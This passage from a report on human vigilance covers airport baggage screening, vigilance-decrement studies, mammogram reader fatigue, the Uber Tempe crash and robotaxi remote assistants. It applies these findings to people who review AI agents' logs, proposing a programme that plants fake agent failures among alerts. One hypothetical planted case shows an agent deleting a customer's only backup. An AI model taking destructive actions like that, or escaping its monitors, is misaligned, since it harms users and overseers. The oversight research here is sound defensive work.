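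In the 2025 experiment by Riz à Porta and colleagues, the difficulty of the threat had the largest effect on misses, followed by how much other objects covered it. A complex bag made detection harder mainly because more objects covered the threat. This suggests that a trainee who finds exposed guns but misses partly covered ones should practise on covered guns, and would gain little from seeing more exposed ones. The effect of threat difficulty is less informative than it looks, because the researchers measured difficulty by how often the airport's screeners had missed each threat, and other screeners from the same airport would be expected to miss the same ones.

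Training on known threats may not prepare screeners for a device missing from the training library. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training* reports four experiments in which novices instead learned to recognise 14 categories of safe items, then searched simulated bags for threats. They could search effectively by ruling out items they knew to be harmless. This training could help with unpredictable threats, but it has not yet been shown to work for experienced screeners, who already know what passengers usually carry.

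Training gains matter only if they carry over to the checkpoint. An agency could check this by comparing TIP results before and after training, but the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) was poorly placed to do so in 2016. GAO found that nearly 14% of airports had submitted no TIP data in 2013. Some had switched TIP off because it was incompatible with new machines, and some with older machines had not sent their results by hand. The TSA had also not analysed national TIP results to improve its training.

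Scores on annual tests are a poor measure of how well screeners find threats. Pass rates rose in 2015 after the TSA let screeners have practice runs at the practical tests and spread the tests over the year. Officials believed the old format had caused unnecessary anxiety. They may well have been right, but if so, the higher pass rates are weak evidence that screeners had become better at finding threats.

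The European Civil Aviation Conference's *Training Task Force addresses emerging training challenges and sets 2026 priorities* (2026) lists staff turnover, the move to new screening techniques and the upkeep of image-recognition skills among current training difficulties. The task force also considered research on the side effects of errors by automated alarms. Hospitals that use AI to mark mammograms face some of the same problems.

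### What a TIP score measures

TIP works as a test only if screeners search for threats rather than signs of editing. In an earlier study, *How realistic is threat image projection for X-ray baggage screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners perceived about two thirds of the projected images as realistic. The software sometimes makes a bomb appear to pass through the solid heel of a shoe, and it can place one at an odd angle when everything else lines up with the tray.

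In the 2025 experiment, 83 professional screeners each judged 600 images, a quarter of which contained projected threats. Placing a threat in an impossible position did not measurably affect detection, perhaps because screeners notice the position only after finding the threat. Odd angles made threats easier to detect, probably because a misaligned object stands out before the screener recognises it. About one image in six had this fault. The researchers estimate that without it, the airport's miss rate would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

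The choice of bags distorts the score more. TIP often projects threats onto simple images, such as a tray with a belt and a watch, while a terrorist would presumably choose a full bag. When Riz à Porta and colleagues left out the simplest images, detection was about ten percentage points lower. A similar drop would bring the airport's 88% detection rate nearer 78%, and that figure would still cover only projected threats.

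Projecting more threats onto fuller bags would help with both problems, because only 6% of images with at least moderate complexity had either problem, compared with 24% of all images. Alternatively, an airport can combine threats and bags in advance and check each image before use, but this works only where the screener cannot see that the image differs from the bag on the belt.

A library also becomes easier as staff learn its images. The TSA replaced images that nearly everybody caught and checked whether images that many people missed were unrealistically difficult. This keeps the test useful but makes scores from different years hard to compare. Suppose a screener catches 95% of easy images and 60% of hard ones. They score about 78% if the library is half easy and half hard. If managers replace half the easy images with hard ones, the score falls to about 69%, although the screener's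 ability has not changed.

TIP images make threats seem more common than they are, which could be a benefit or a source of error. If screeners cannot tell projected bombs from real ones, the extra alertness should apply to both, and TIP scores remain a fair guide to how well screeners detect real threats as long as the projections continue. If they can tell the difference, they may stay alert for TIP images while treating real threats as almost impossible. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, warns that it may not yet be possible to make TIP images realistic enough to change how common screeners think threats are. In the same guide, CREST notes that short, widely spaced bursts of several TIP images can work just as well, which would interrupt the work less often.

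Because a TIP score counts only catches, an airport cannot tell from it whether a screener is skilled or simply flags many bags unless it also knows the screener's false-alarm rate. Real threats are so rare that the share of ordinary bags a screener flags is a reasonable estimate of that rate, as long as managers exclude bags flagged for other reasons, such as a bottle of water.

Using the scores for discipline would distort them further. If managers punish missed projections but not needless searches, a screener has good reason to flag more bags. If they punish both, the safest course may be to get very good at recognising projections. In the American system, a low TIP score led to more training, while dismissal depended on the annual tests. Separating the two seems wise, because people are more likely to learn from a test when their job does not depend on the result. The people who run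 the tests can face pressure too. In 2015 the TSA decided that earlier results from one of its covert testing programmes were unreliable and that the pass rates were probably too high. It then hired a contractor to carry out independent checks.

### An equivalent programme for reviewers of AI logs

The following design applies the airport method to people who review AI agents' logs. It is an inference from airport practice and the experiments on rare targets, because the closest test so far, Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, did not examine whether repeated planting and feedback would improve people's performance.

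The library would need to show each failure in full, with enough context for reviewers to judge it. For example, a user might ask an agent to free disk space, and forty steps later the agent might delete a customer's only backup. Real incidents, near misses and red-team exercises could supply such cases. The library should also contain harmless cases that look alarming, such as a deletion the user explicitly requested. Otherwise reviewers may learn that every alarming deletion is a test, and the organisation will have no good measure of false alarms.

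Planted logs can have faults like those of projected bombs. A timestamp might be out of sequence, or a username might belong to nobody in the company. Before an item is used, experienced reviewers should try to pick it out from a set of real logs. The problem is harder when reviewers can query the live system, because they will find, for example, that a backup the log shows as deleted still exists. Airports have the same difficulty with images prepared in advance. The organisation would have to copy the relevant system for the test or limit planted items to cases that reviewers judge from the log alone.

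The library would probably need refreshing more often than an airport's, because companies replace AI models several times a year and a new model may fail in new ways. Staff could reasonably add cases whenever the agent or its monitor changes, and review the whole library every month. As at the TSA, they would retire cases that nearly everybody catches and check those that nearly everybody misses for wrong labels. A reserve of unchanged cases, each shown to any given reviewer only once, would allow comparisons over time.

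Planting failures among the alerts would do little by itself to make failures seem common. At the company imagined earlier, each of six reviewers sees about 170 alerts a day, of which fewer than two are real. Adding four planted failures to each reviewer's day would raise the prevalence from 1% to about 3% and take 12 minutes to read. Raising it to 50% would take about 165 planted failures, nearly doubling the work. Planted failures therefore suit measurement and occasional feedback better, while separate practice sessions could provide the high prevalence that changed people's criterion in Wolfe's experiments.

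Those sessions would take longer than they do at an airport. The Swiss group's screeners judged 600 X-ray images in 60 to 90 minutes, including breaks. At three minutes per log, even a block of 80 logs would take four hours. A more practical session might use 20 short excerpts, half of them containing bad actions, with an explanation after each answer. Nobody knows whether 20 would be enough. Managers should watch the false-alarm rate afterwards, since a session that only makes reviewers flag more could overload the people who handle escalations. To improve d′ as well, the explanations would have to show reviewers which evidence separates a bad action from a harmless one, including what the agent's normal work looks like.

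A projected bomb exists only on a screen, but a reviewer who finds a planted failure might suspend a customer's account or wake a security team. Safe removal would require several precautions:

- The planted record appears only in the review software, under a hidden identifier, and never enters the real log.
- The software intercepts the reviewer's response before it can change an account, stop an agent or page anybody. It then reveals the test and explains the evidence.
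- If the planted record covered a real alert, the reviewer still has to judge the real one.
- The software excludes planted items from incident statistics and from the data that train triage models. A system like L2DHF, which reuses analysts' answers, could otherwise treat an invented failure as a precedent.
- Somebody outside the review team holds a list of active items and can remove them all at once during a real emergency.

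Even with these precautions, reviewers who know about the programme might dismiss a real failure as another test. OpenAI's responders did something similar on 27 June, when they traced an alert to a hacking evaluation and let the run continue. Reviewers should treat every item as real until the software shows that it was planted, and they should never have to guess.

Seeding test cases should not replace a second reviewer where a miss would be disastrous. In simulated breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting extra test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. A second reviewer would cost too much for most logs, but may be a better use of reviewers' time than seeding for the few actions that could destroy data or open a company's network to an attacker.

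Managers could use monthly results to choose each reviewer's next practice cases, and leave certification to a separate examination. With four planted items a day, a reviewer would see about 80 in a working month, which is enough to reveal a serious general problem. But if the library covers twenty kinds of failure, the reviewer would see only about four of each, far too few to judge anyone on a single kind. Managers would learn much sooner from the team's combined results which kinds of failure the next course should cover.

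## Attention over long watches, in the laboratory and at work

European airport screeners normally view cabin-baggage images for no more than 20 minutes at a time. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) cites an airport security expert's belief that this limit, which does not come from research on X-ray images, rests on laboratory studies of people watching for rare signals. Those studies, which began with wartime radar, suggest that attention fades within about half an hour. Studies of radiologists and screeners at work are more encouraging for AI oversight, where the same decline would mean that overseers missed more and more during a normal shift.

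### Mackworth's clock test

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines, according to the review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. Shalev describes his test in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A pointer moved around a blank white dial, one step every second. Twelve times in 20 minutes it jumped two steps, and the watcher had to report the jump. A watcher who looked away during a jump had no later chance to see it. These jumps made up 1% of the movements, about the same as the share of real problems among the alerts at the company imagined earlier.

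During a two-hour watch, detections fell by about 10% after the first half-hour, then declined more slowly over the other three.

Mackworth also tried ways to prevent the decline. Watchers who rested for half an hour after the first half-hour recovered completely. Others had to wait for a telephone call while watching the clock. They did worse overall, but improved sharply when the caller told them after an hour to try harder. Another group had a second display, on which an aircraft supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour. They knew to expect more signals then, but this made no difference. In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) add that telling people how well they were doing could also reduce or remove the decline, whereas urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. Mackworth's caller also urged watchers to try harder, so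 the interruption probably helped more than the words.

### Why people detect less over time

According to resource theory, paying attention uses up a limited mental supply, so people's attention should decline faster when items arrive faster. Underload theory attributes the decline to monotony, because people with too little to do let their minds wander and stop taking in what is in front of them. A slow stream of items should then be worse than a fast one.

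People may also change their criterion for reporting a signal. Someone new to a task may expect more signals than there are, and become reluctant to report one after learning how rare they are. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies that strongly supported this explanation. This change resembles the effect of rare threats on airport screeners, but develops within a single session.

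Psychologists have disagreed since 1963 about whether sensitivity (d′) falls as well. That year Broadbent and Gregory found only a stricter criterion, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor, who used a faster task, found a loss of sensitivity. Parasuraman later proposed, as a compromise, that sensitivity falls only when items arrive quickly and people have to compare each one with a standard held in memory. But in 1995 See and colleagues analysed 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity had fallen in most of the conditions, including many that did not fit Parasuraman's description.

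Thomson and colleagues objected that very low false-alarm rates could make a change of criterion look like a loss of sensitivity. Suppose a watcher wrongly flags one harmless item in 1,000, and each half of a session contains 200 harmless items. The watcher will usually raise no false alarms in either half, so the measured false-alarm rate cannot fall. If the watcher grows more reluctant to report signals and the hit rate falls from 0.90 to 0.75, the calculated d′ will drop by 0.61, although the watcher can tell signals from harmless items as well as before.

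To test this, Thomson and colleagues asked people to look for the names of four-legged animals and included the names of other animals as near misses, which produced enough false alarms to count. When they analysed only the targets and near misses, the criterion changed but sensitivity did not. Critics replied that Thomson's team had ignored large parts of the literature.

McCarley and Yamani (2021) used a better method in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*. They varied the strength of the signal and plotted how often people reported it at each strength, both at the beginning and at the end of the session. If sensitivity falls, the curve becomes flatter. If people become more reluctant to report a signal, the curve shifts towards stronger signals. If their attention lapses, they miss even obvious signals, and the curve levels off below 100%. The 99 young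 adults in the experiment showed all three changes.

Later studies have mostly confirmed the reluctance and the lapses. *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task* (Gyles, Yusuke and McCarley, 2021), an online replication, found only weak evidence of lower sensitivity. A 2023 commentary, *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, found no loss of sensitivity among 553 people on a different task. It suggests that McCarley and Yamani's participants may have been forgetting the standard they had to compare each item with, rather than seeing less well. *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again* (Inman, Sato and colleagues, 2023), a preregistered study, attributed most of the decline to reluctance and lapses. The preprint *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* reports decisive evidence against a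 loss of sensitivity among 356 people, even though the task was designed to make such a loss likely, with items arriving at 40 a minute against a noisy background.

Lapses are easy to misdiagnose from hit and false-alarm rates alone. Suppose the reviewer from the first section whose morning hit rate was 0.90 and false-alarm rate 0.10 passes a fifth of the afternoon's items without taking them in. The rates fall to 0.72 and 0.08, so d′ falls from 2.56 to 1.99 and c rises from 0 to 0.41. A manager would conclude that the reviewer had become less able and more reluctant to flag, even though they judge the items they read as well as they did in the morning. Asking them to flag more readily would not help with the items they never took in, but a break or an interruption like Mackworth's telephone call might.

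Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single theory will explain every decline, and they think it is too early to rule out lost sensitivity in all kinds of watching. In *Advances in vigilance research* (September 2026), Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek still counted the cause of the decline among the field's central questions.

### Reading mammograms in the opposite order

In England, two specialists read each woman's mammograms, normally going through a batch in the same order. If they tire, both will be at their worst for the same women. In a trial called CO-OPS, software reversed the order for the second reader in randomly chosen batches. The trial's protocol, *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, predicted that this would help readers find more cancers, because each would be at their best for different women. The trial ran for a year at 46 centres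 and included more than a million women. In 2016 the researchers reported that reversing the order had no effect.

Despite its size, the trial was a weak test of what happens in long sessions. The median batch contained 35 women, which takes about 40 minutes to read at the average of 69 seconds each. Many readers read several batches without a break, but the order was reversed only within each batch. If a batch was third for both readers, for instance, both would still have seen every woman in it late in the session.

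Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, therefore used decision time stamps to follow 360 readers through longer sessions. They counted any gap of at least 20 minutes between decisions as a break.

| Women read since the last break | Share recalled for tests | Average time per woman |
|---|---|---|
| Start of session | 4.66% | 73.7 s |
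| 100 | 3.69% | 60.6 s |
| 200 | 3.24% | 55.1 s |

Readers became faster and recalled fewer healthy women, while the number of cancers they found did not change significantly. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think the readers' criterion rose and their d′ stayed about the same. Readers in England recall women on fairly slight suspicion, so when they apply a somewhat stricter criterion, the women they no longer recall are mostly those whose images show little wrong.

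A small decline in detection is still possible. For every five additional women, the odds of finding a cancer were multiplied by 0.998, with a 95% interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Over 100 women, this compounds to a fall of about 4% in the odds, with an interval from an 11% fall to a 2% rise.

This matters for the apparent disagreement with a Norwegian study of 148 radiologists and 610,104 women. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues report that the Norwegian radiologists found 5% fewer cancers by the 100th case than in the first ten, a statistically significant decline. The best estimates from the two countries are therefore almost the same. The Norwegian radiologists also made about 10 fewer false recalls per 1,000 women while missing 0.2 more cancers per 1,000, or about 50 fewer false recalls for each additional cancer missed. Both declines are much less steep than the fatigue curve for radiologists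 that Zhang and colleagues used to test FALCON.

The English time stamps come from a trial, but nobody randomly assigned readers to long or short sessions. The researchers checked that the women seen late in a session were not easier cases, and recalls also fell in batches read in reverse order. The pattern also held when they compared only sessions above a given length, so a few fast readers with long sessions could not have produced it. But a reader who felt tired after 60 women could stop, and nobody knows how that reader would have done with the 150th. The results support letting specialists read for as long as they choose, but are much weaker evidence for making them continue.

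Mammograms also differ from Mackworth's clock because each image stays on the screen until the reader decides, so a moment's inattention only delays the decision. This difference probably matters. According to Klein and Feltmate, Broadbent concluded decades ago that detection does not decline when the signal stays in view. An agent's log and an approval request also remain available until the overseer gets to them. A live feed of an agent's actions is closer to the clock, because the next action may arrive before the overseer has taken in the last.

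### Baggage screeners beyond 20 minutes

Airport screeners have less control over their pace than radiologists, since passengers keep arriving. Meuter and Lacherez (2016) used threat image projection (TIP) data to study sessions of up to 30 minutes. Buser and colleagues report that these screeners showed no decline at low workloads. When they viewed more than 5.4 images a minute, their hit rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30, by which point they were missing about twice as many threats as at the start. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for research on airport security, describes what appears to be the same study and puts the start of the decline at ten minutes. Both accounts can be right, because the decline began slowly and then accelerated.

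Buser and colleagues tested longer screening sessions at an international airport over 18 weeks. They randomly assigned screeners to the usual sessions of about 20 minutes or sessions of up to 60 minutes, which the screeners could end whenever they felt tired. Everyone worked in a quiet room away from the checkpoint. The analysis covered the 41 screeners who completed at least eight sessions.

| | Up to 60 minutes | About 20 minutes |
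|---|---|---|
| Screeners | 22 | 19 |
| Average session | 34.7 min | 20.8 min |
| Fictional threats caught | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| Bags sent for a manual search | 11.3% | 12.0% |

The two groups caught almost the same share of threats, but there were so few screeners, and their scores varied so widely, that the true difference could be over four percentage points in either direction. Sessions in the longer group also averaged only 35 minutes, so the study provides much less evidence about the last part of the hour than its design suggests.

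Within the longer sessions, the hit rate fell when the workload was high, but did not fall significantly when it was low or average. According to the study's statistical model, a screener with a workload one standard deviation above average would catch about 87% of threats fairly early in a session and 81% fairly late. As time went on, screeners also decided faster and sent fewer bags for a search.

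Neither resource theory nor underload theory fits this pattern well. Underload theory predicts the worst decline when there is little to do, and resource theory predicts that people who have run out of resources will slow down rather than speed up. Buser and colleagues favour Rubinstein's theory that people protect their resources by working faster and saying "threat" less often. They could not confirm that only the criterion had changed, because their data did not show which of the searched bags contained something prohibited.

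Both airport studies found that pace matters, but they differ on how fast is too fast. The longer group in Buser's study averaged roughly seven images a minute (total images divided by time spent), well above the 5.4 at which Meuter and Lacherez saw a decline, yet its hit rate did not fall significantly. The quiet room, easier bags or the freedom to stop might explain the difference, so an airport could not simply copy either figure.

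Differences among the screeners accounted for 5.5 times as much of the variation in hit rate as session time, workload, date and time of day combined. An airport might therefore catch more threats by finding and training its weakest screeners than by shortening everyone's sessions.

### What a long shift mixes together

A reviewer who got up at six, started work at eight and returned from a break at four in the afternoon has been awake for ten hours and may have read 140 alerts, but has only just sat down. If this reviewer misses something, "the end of a long shift" could refer to the time since the last break, the number of items reviewed, the hours awake or the time of day. The studies separate these only in part:

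| Study | Time since a break | Items reviewed | Hours awake | Time of day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mackworth's clock | Up to 2 hours | Rose in step with time | No | No |
| English mammograms | Rose with the number of items | Up to 200 | No | No |
| Meuter and Lacherez | Up to 30 minutes | Images per minute | No | No |
| Buser and colleagues | Up to 60 minutes | Images per minute | No | Adjusted for, 04:00 to 20:00 |

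Buser and colleagues controlled for time of day so that changes in passengers and their bags would not distort the other results. Hit rates did not clearly differ between two-hour periods, but there were few evening sessions, so the odds of catching a threat between 18:00 and 20:00 could have been anywhere from less than half to nearly one and a half times those at midday.

Evidence on hours awake comes mainly from a different test, the psychomotor vigilance task, in which people press a key as soon as a timer starts to run. Klein and Feltmate report that losing all or part of a night's sleep has a moderate to large effect on the results, even when the test lasts only three minutes. Three minutes is too short for the task to tire anyone much, so the effect must come mostly from the lost sleep. A manager who sees reviewers fail at the end of a night shift may therefore need to change the roster,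 since a ten-minute break cannot replace sleep.

None of the four studies followed the same people through a full shift. The English analysis came closest because the researchers also counted cases from the start of the working day, ignoring shorter breaks. Detection still showed no clear decline by the 200th woman, but reading 200 women's images takes only about four hours at the average pace.

There is less evidence on people who oversee AI. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, testers who had answered more requests refused fewer of them, but the experiment did not cover a full shift. It also measured fatigue by the number of requests, so it cannot show whether a programmer who answered 50 requests over a whole day would do better than one who answered them in a single session.

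### Breaks and rotation

Rest works well on tasks like Mackworth's, in which signals come and go at a fixed pace, and short breaks may be enough. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment with a similar clock in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. For an overseer of a live feed, a short pause every few minutes may be more practical than half an hour away, as long as a colleague covers the feed or the agent stops too.

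Evidence from self-paced work offers less support for compulsory breaks. Buser and colleagues summarise an experiment by Chavaillaz and others in which novices searched simulated baggage images for an hour. One group had a ten-minute break every 20 minutes, another had a five-minute break every 20 minutes, and a third rested when they liked. All three groups did equally well.

Control over when to stop may matter for screeners' wellbeing. In a laboratory study from 2020, Buser's group had professional screeners work for an hour with or without scheduled breaks, and those without breaks reported more distress. In the later airport study, the screeners with longer sessions could stop when they wanted. They reported no more distress than the others and were more engaged, though they may also have been more aware of taking part in research. On average, the 15 who answered questions about session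 length found it hard to continue after about 39 minutes and thought 32 minutes ideal.

Breaks can also bring back some false alarms, with little or no gain in cancers found. The English readers recalled about 5% of women at the start of the working day and 4.7% after a break of at least 20 minutes, compared with 3.2% late in a long session. In *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms*, Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues (2012) had already found that seven readers at one centre recalled more women in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten. A team that reviews AI logs might likewise see a burst of needless escalations after lunch.

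Based on the 2024 analysis, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend uninterrupted sessions of up to 200 women for readers who want them. By contrast, the rule they cite for English cervical screening requires a break every 10 to 15 minutes. Buser and colleagues are more cautious, suggesting that airports consider sessions of 30 to 40 minutes after the study has been repeated elsewhere and then at busy checkpoints.

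There is less evidence for rotation than for rest. In the airport study, screeners in both groups either took a break or moved to another checkpoint position after each session, so the results cannot show which helped more. In the laboratory, rest restores detection better than a change of task does. The benefit of a change also depends on the new task, so moving a tired reviewer from one queue of alerts to another may help very little.

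For people who review AI logs, a limit on pace has better support than a fixed limit on minutes, because in both airport studies the decline appeared only when screeners were busy. But items per minute would be a poor measure of how busy a log reviewer is. The single overseer at the company imagined earlier had 28 seconds for each alert, or about two alerts a minute. That is slower than the pace at either airport, but each alert takes three minutes to read. A sensible limit would be based on how the time available compares with the time a careful judgement takes, and would let reviewers stop when they notice they are skimming.

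## Safety drivers and remote staff of self-driving cars

Unlike an agent's log, a moving car does not wait while the person supervising it takes a break, and it may give no sign that it is about to fail. Self-driving car companies employ people in three different jobs:

- A safety driver sits behind the wheel of a test car, watches the road and takes over when the car makes a mistake.
- A remote assistant sits in an office and answers when a car asks for help, for example by suggesting a path around a closed lane. The car still does the driving.
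- A remote driver steers and brakes the car over a network connection.

Alert triage helps remote assistants because requests form a queue. They can help a car that is blocking a junction before checking whether another car's seats are clean. Triage does little for safety drivers, because they have to catch failures that the car has not recognised, which produce no alert or one that comes too late to use. Staff can use triage to decide which car gets a remote driver, but from then on the driver needs unbroken attention and a fast connection.

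### The Tempe crash

The fullest record of a safety driver's failure is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road.

Uber's operator had to watch both the road and the automated system, with her hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. She also had to record unusual events on a tablet.

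The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time the label changed, it ignored her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Uber had also not designed it to expect people to cross the road away from a crossing. The software identified the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second, partly in case of a false alarm and partly to let the operator take over. It sounded an alert only after that delay, about 0.2 seconds before impact.

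A camera inside the car recorded where the operator was looking. During the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds, on the lap before the crash and on the same stretch of road where it happened. She looked down 23 times in about the last three minutes. Her final glance began six seconds before impact and lasted five seconds. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

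She told investigators that she had been using the tablet, but its data showed no interaction at the time. Streaming records show that a television programme was playing on her account throughout the trip. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

The NTSB described the operator's distraction before the crash as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less carefully because it rarely fails. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and she had completed it 73 times in autonomous mode. The explanation is plausible, but it comes from research on other automated systems, and nobody can know whether she would have left the phone alone in a less reliable car. The crash provides little evidence about how attention fades over a long watch, as it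 does in the laboratory, because investigators found no evidence of fatigue and the operator was already looking down at the console before the car reached a public road.

### Training and supervision at Uber

Training lasted at least three weeks. New operators learned company policy and how the car handled, practised on a closed course, and passed written and driving tests before going out with a mentor. The closed course used motorised dummies as pedestrians, some of which crossed where pedestrians should not. The operator had therefore prepared for almost exactly this hazard, and the NTSB ruled out inexperience or lack of knowledge as a factor, so more training of the same kind would probably not have helped.

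When she joined in June 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. That autumn, Uber replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. The remaining operator had to look away from the road to use the tablet. According to the NTSB, the change also removed someone who could have spotted a hazard or reminded the driver of their responsibilities. A colleague in the car would probably have deterred her from streaming television for 40 minutes.

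Uber could have seen the same behaviour on its recordings, but managers seldom reviewed them, usually only after someone reported a violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had watched this operator's videos. She had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

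Regular checks would have taken little time. The Tempe centre had 254 operators and 16 supervisors, so watching ten randomly chosen minutes of each operator's driving every week would have taken about 42 hours a week in total, or less than three hours per supervisor. Ten minutes would almost certainly have been enough to catch an operator who looked down a third of the time, as long as the clip came from a trip on which she did so.

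The NTSB, which does not assign blame or legal liability, named the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. Two further factors were that the pedestrian crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and that Arizona did not oversee testing sufficiently. A company that expects complacency has to guard against it, though the operator also broke a clear rule against phones.

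Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, with several changes:

- Two people ride in each car again, and the one in the driver's seat only watches the road and takes over in an emergency.
- A camera sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor, who reviews the video.
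- Nobody spends more than four hours of a shift in the driver's seat, and there is a compulsory break after two.
- Operators receive at least 30 hours of instruction before they operate a test car, and have to recertify every year.

The chime alerts a safety driver to their own behaviour rather than the car's, so it works even when the software has not recognised any danger. However, a camera can only detect where the driver is looking, and a driver may stare at the road while thinking about something else.

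Uber also made the car less dependent on its driver. It removed the one-second delay and stopped disabling Volvo's own emergency braking, which it had done mainly to avoid radar interference. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements and found that its system would have avoided the collision in 17 and cut the speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, but independent track tests also found that the system could avoid such a collision or greatly reduce the speed. The NTSB said the new oversight of operators "begins to address" the deficiencies, which seems fair given how little testing Uber had resumed.

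### What companies disclose about remote assistants

A driverless car has nobody inside to notice a failure, and remote assistants do not take over that job. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, says that its assistants do not watch cars and wait for trouble. Remote assistance covers only the difficulties that the car detects, so if a car misjudged a pedestrian, as Uber's did, and sent no request for help, nobody in the office would know in time.

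In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, answered for Aurora, which runs driverless trucks. Five of the companies' letters give enough detail to compare:

| Company | Location of staff | Training | Shifts and breaks | Performance checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | Certification for each type of request, repeated every six months | Typically nine-hour shifts; staff can log out when tired | Correctness and handling time; monthly coaching |
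| Tesla | Texas, California | Classroom, driving and simulated cases | 7.5 hours of active work and an hour of breaks | Random audits of requests |
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Courses, shadowing and assisted practice | 12-hour day or night shifts, with breaks away from the desk | Performance figures; investigation of errors |
| May Mobility | Michigan | Multi-day course, simulation and supervised live work | A ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, plus lunch | Reviews of past requests; direct observation |
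| Motional | Nevada | About 60 days | Not stated | Success rate and time taken |

Nuro and Zoox also use only staff in the United States. Waymo says in *Advice, not control* (2026) that it has about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. About half are in the Philippines and are licensed there. A more experienced team in the United States deals with collisions and the police.

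Almost all of these figures come from the companies themselves. For *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey compared the companies' replies and asked follow-up questions, but did not inspect the operations. TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audited Waymo's programme in 2025 and spent several days at a Waymo site. It confirmed that Waymo followed an industry guide to remote assistance, according to Waymo's letter. By contrast, the NTSB took its figures on the Tempe operator's glances and streaming from video and electronic records.

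In their letters, the companies give no error rates and don't mention planting test requests in live work. They therefore offer no evidence that an Aurora assistant answers as well in the eleventh hour of a shift as in the first. Waymo and Motional also measure speed, which could encourage hasty answers unless managers give more weight to correctness. May Mobility turns badly handled requests into training simulations, which is a sensible way to build the kind of case library suggested earlier for reviewers of AI logs.

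Training also has to change as the work changes. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of Motional's remote interactions in 2022 but about 6% by March 2026. These percentages suggest that an assistant trained in 2022 would have practised mostly for a problem that the cars now usually solve themselves, although they do not show whether the total number of interactions fell.

The companies say that their cars will refuse unsafe advice. Markey's office casts doubt on this by citing an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. A car can reject a path that its sensors show is blocked, but it is probably much worse at rejecting wrong information when it has requested help because it could not interpret the scene.

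Markey's office also found no federal standards for remote assistance. The companies' letters contain little about state rules. Zoox says its training meets section 227.38(f) of California's vehicle regulations, and Nuro says the state reviews its California-based assistants and adds them to its permits. Neither company mentions a limit on the number of cars per person. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey has asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to investigate the industry's remote operations.

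### Response time and remote driving

Markey's office pays particular attention to latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the car and remote staff. Waymo gives median one-way latencies of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. May Mobility reported 100 to 140 milliseconds, with a worst case of 500. In remote assistance, a tenth of a second usually matters less than the time it takes for someone to become free and understand the scene. Waymo says only that a request takes "a matter of seconds" on average, which doesn't show how long the slowest requests take.

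Latency matters much more for a remote driver. Research cited by Markey's office suggests that remote driving can become dangerous at a latency of 300 milliseconds. Tesla lets staff drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph as a last resort, and at that speed the car travels about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds. Tesla did not disclose its latency. Waymo says that it does not use remote drivers, though trained staff can prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph, a function it had used only in training.

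### Why cars per person says little

The number of staff a fleet keeps busy depends on how often its cars ask for help and how long each answer takes:

staff busy = cars × requests per car per hour × hours per request

If each of Waymo's 3,000 cars made one 30-second request an hour, 25 of the 70 assistants would be busy on average. Another company might have only ten cars per person, but if each car made six one-minute requests an hour, its staff would always be busy. These request rates are invented, because all seven companies refused to disclose theirs. Waymo argues that the raw number of requests would be misleading, since its cars resolve the vast majority before anyone answers. It could publish the number that people do answer, along with the longest waits.

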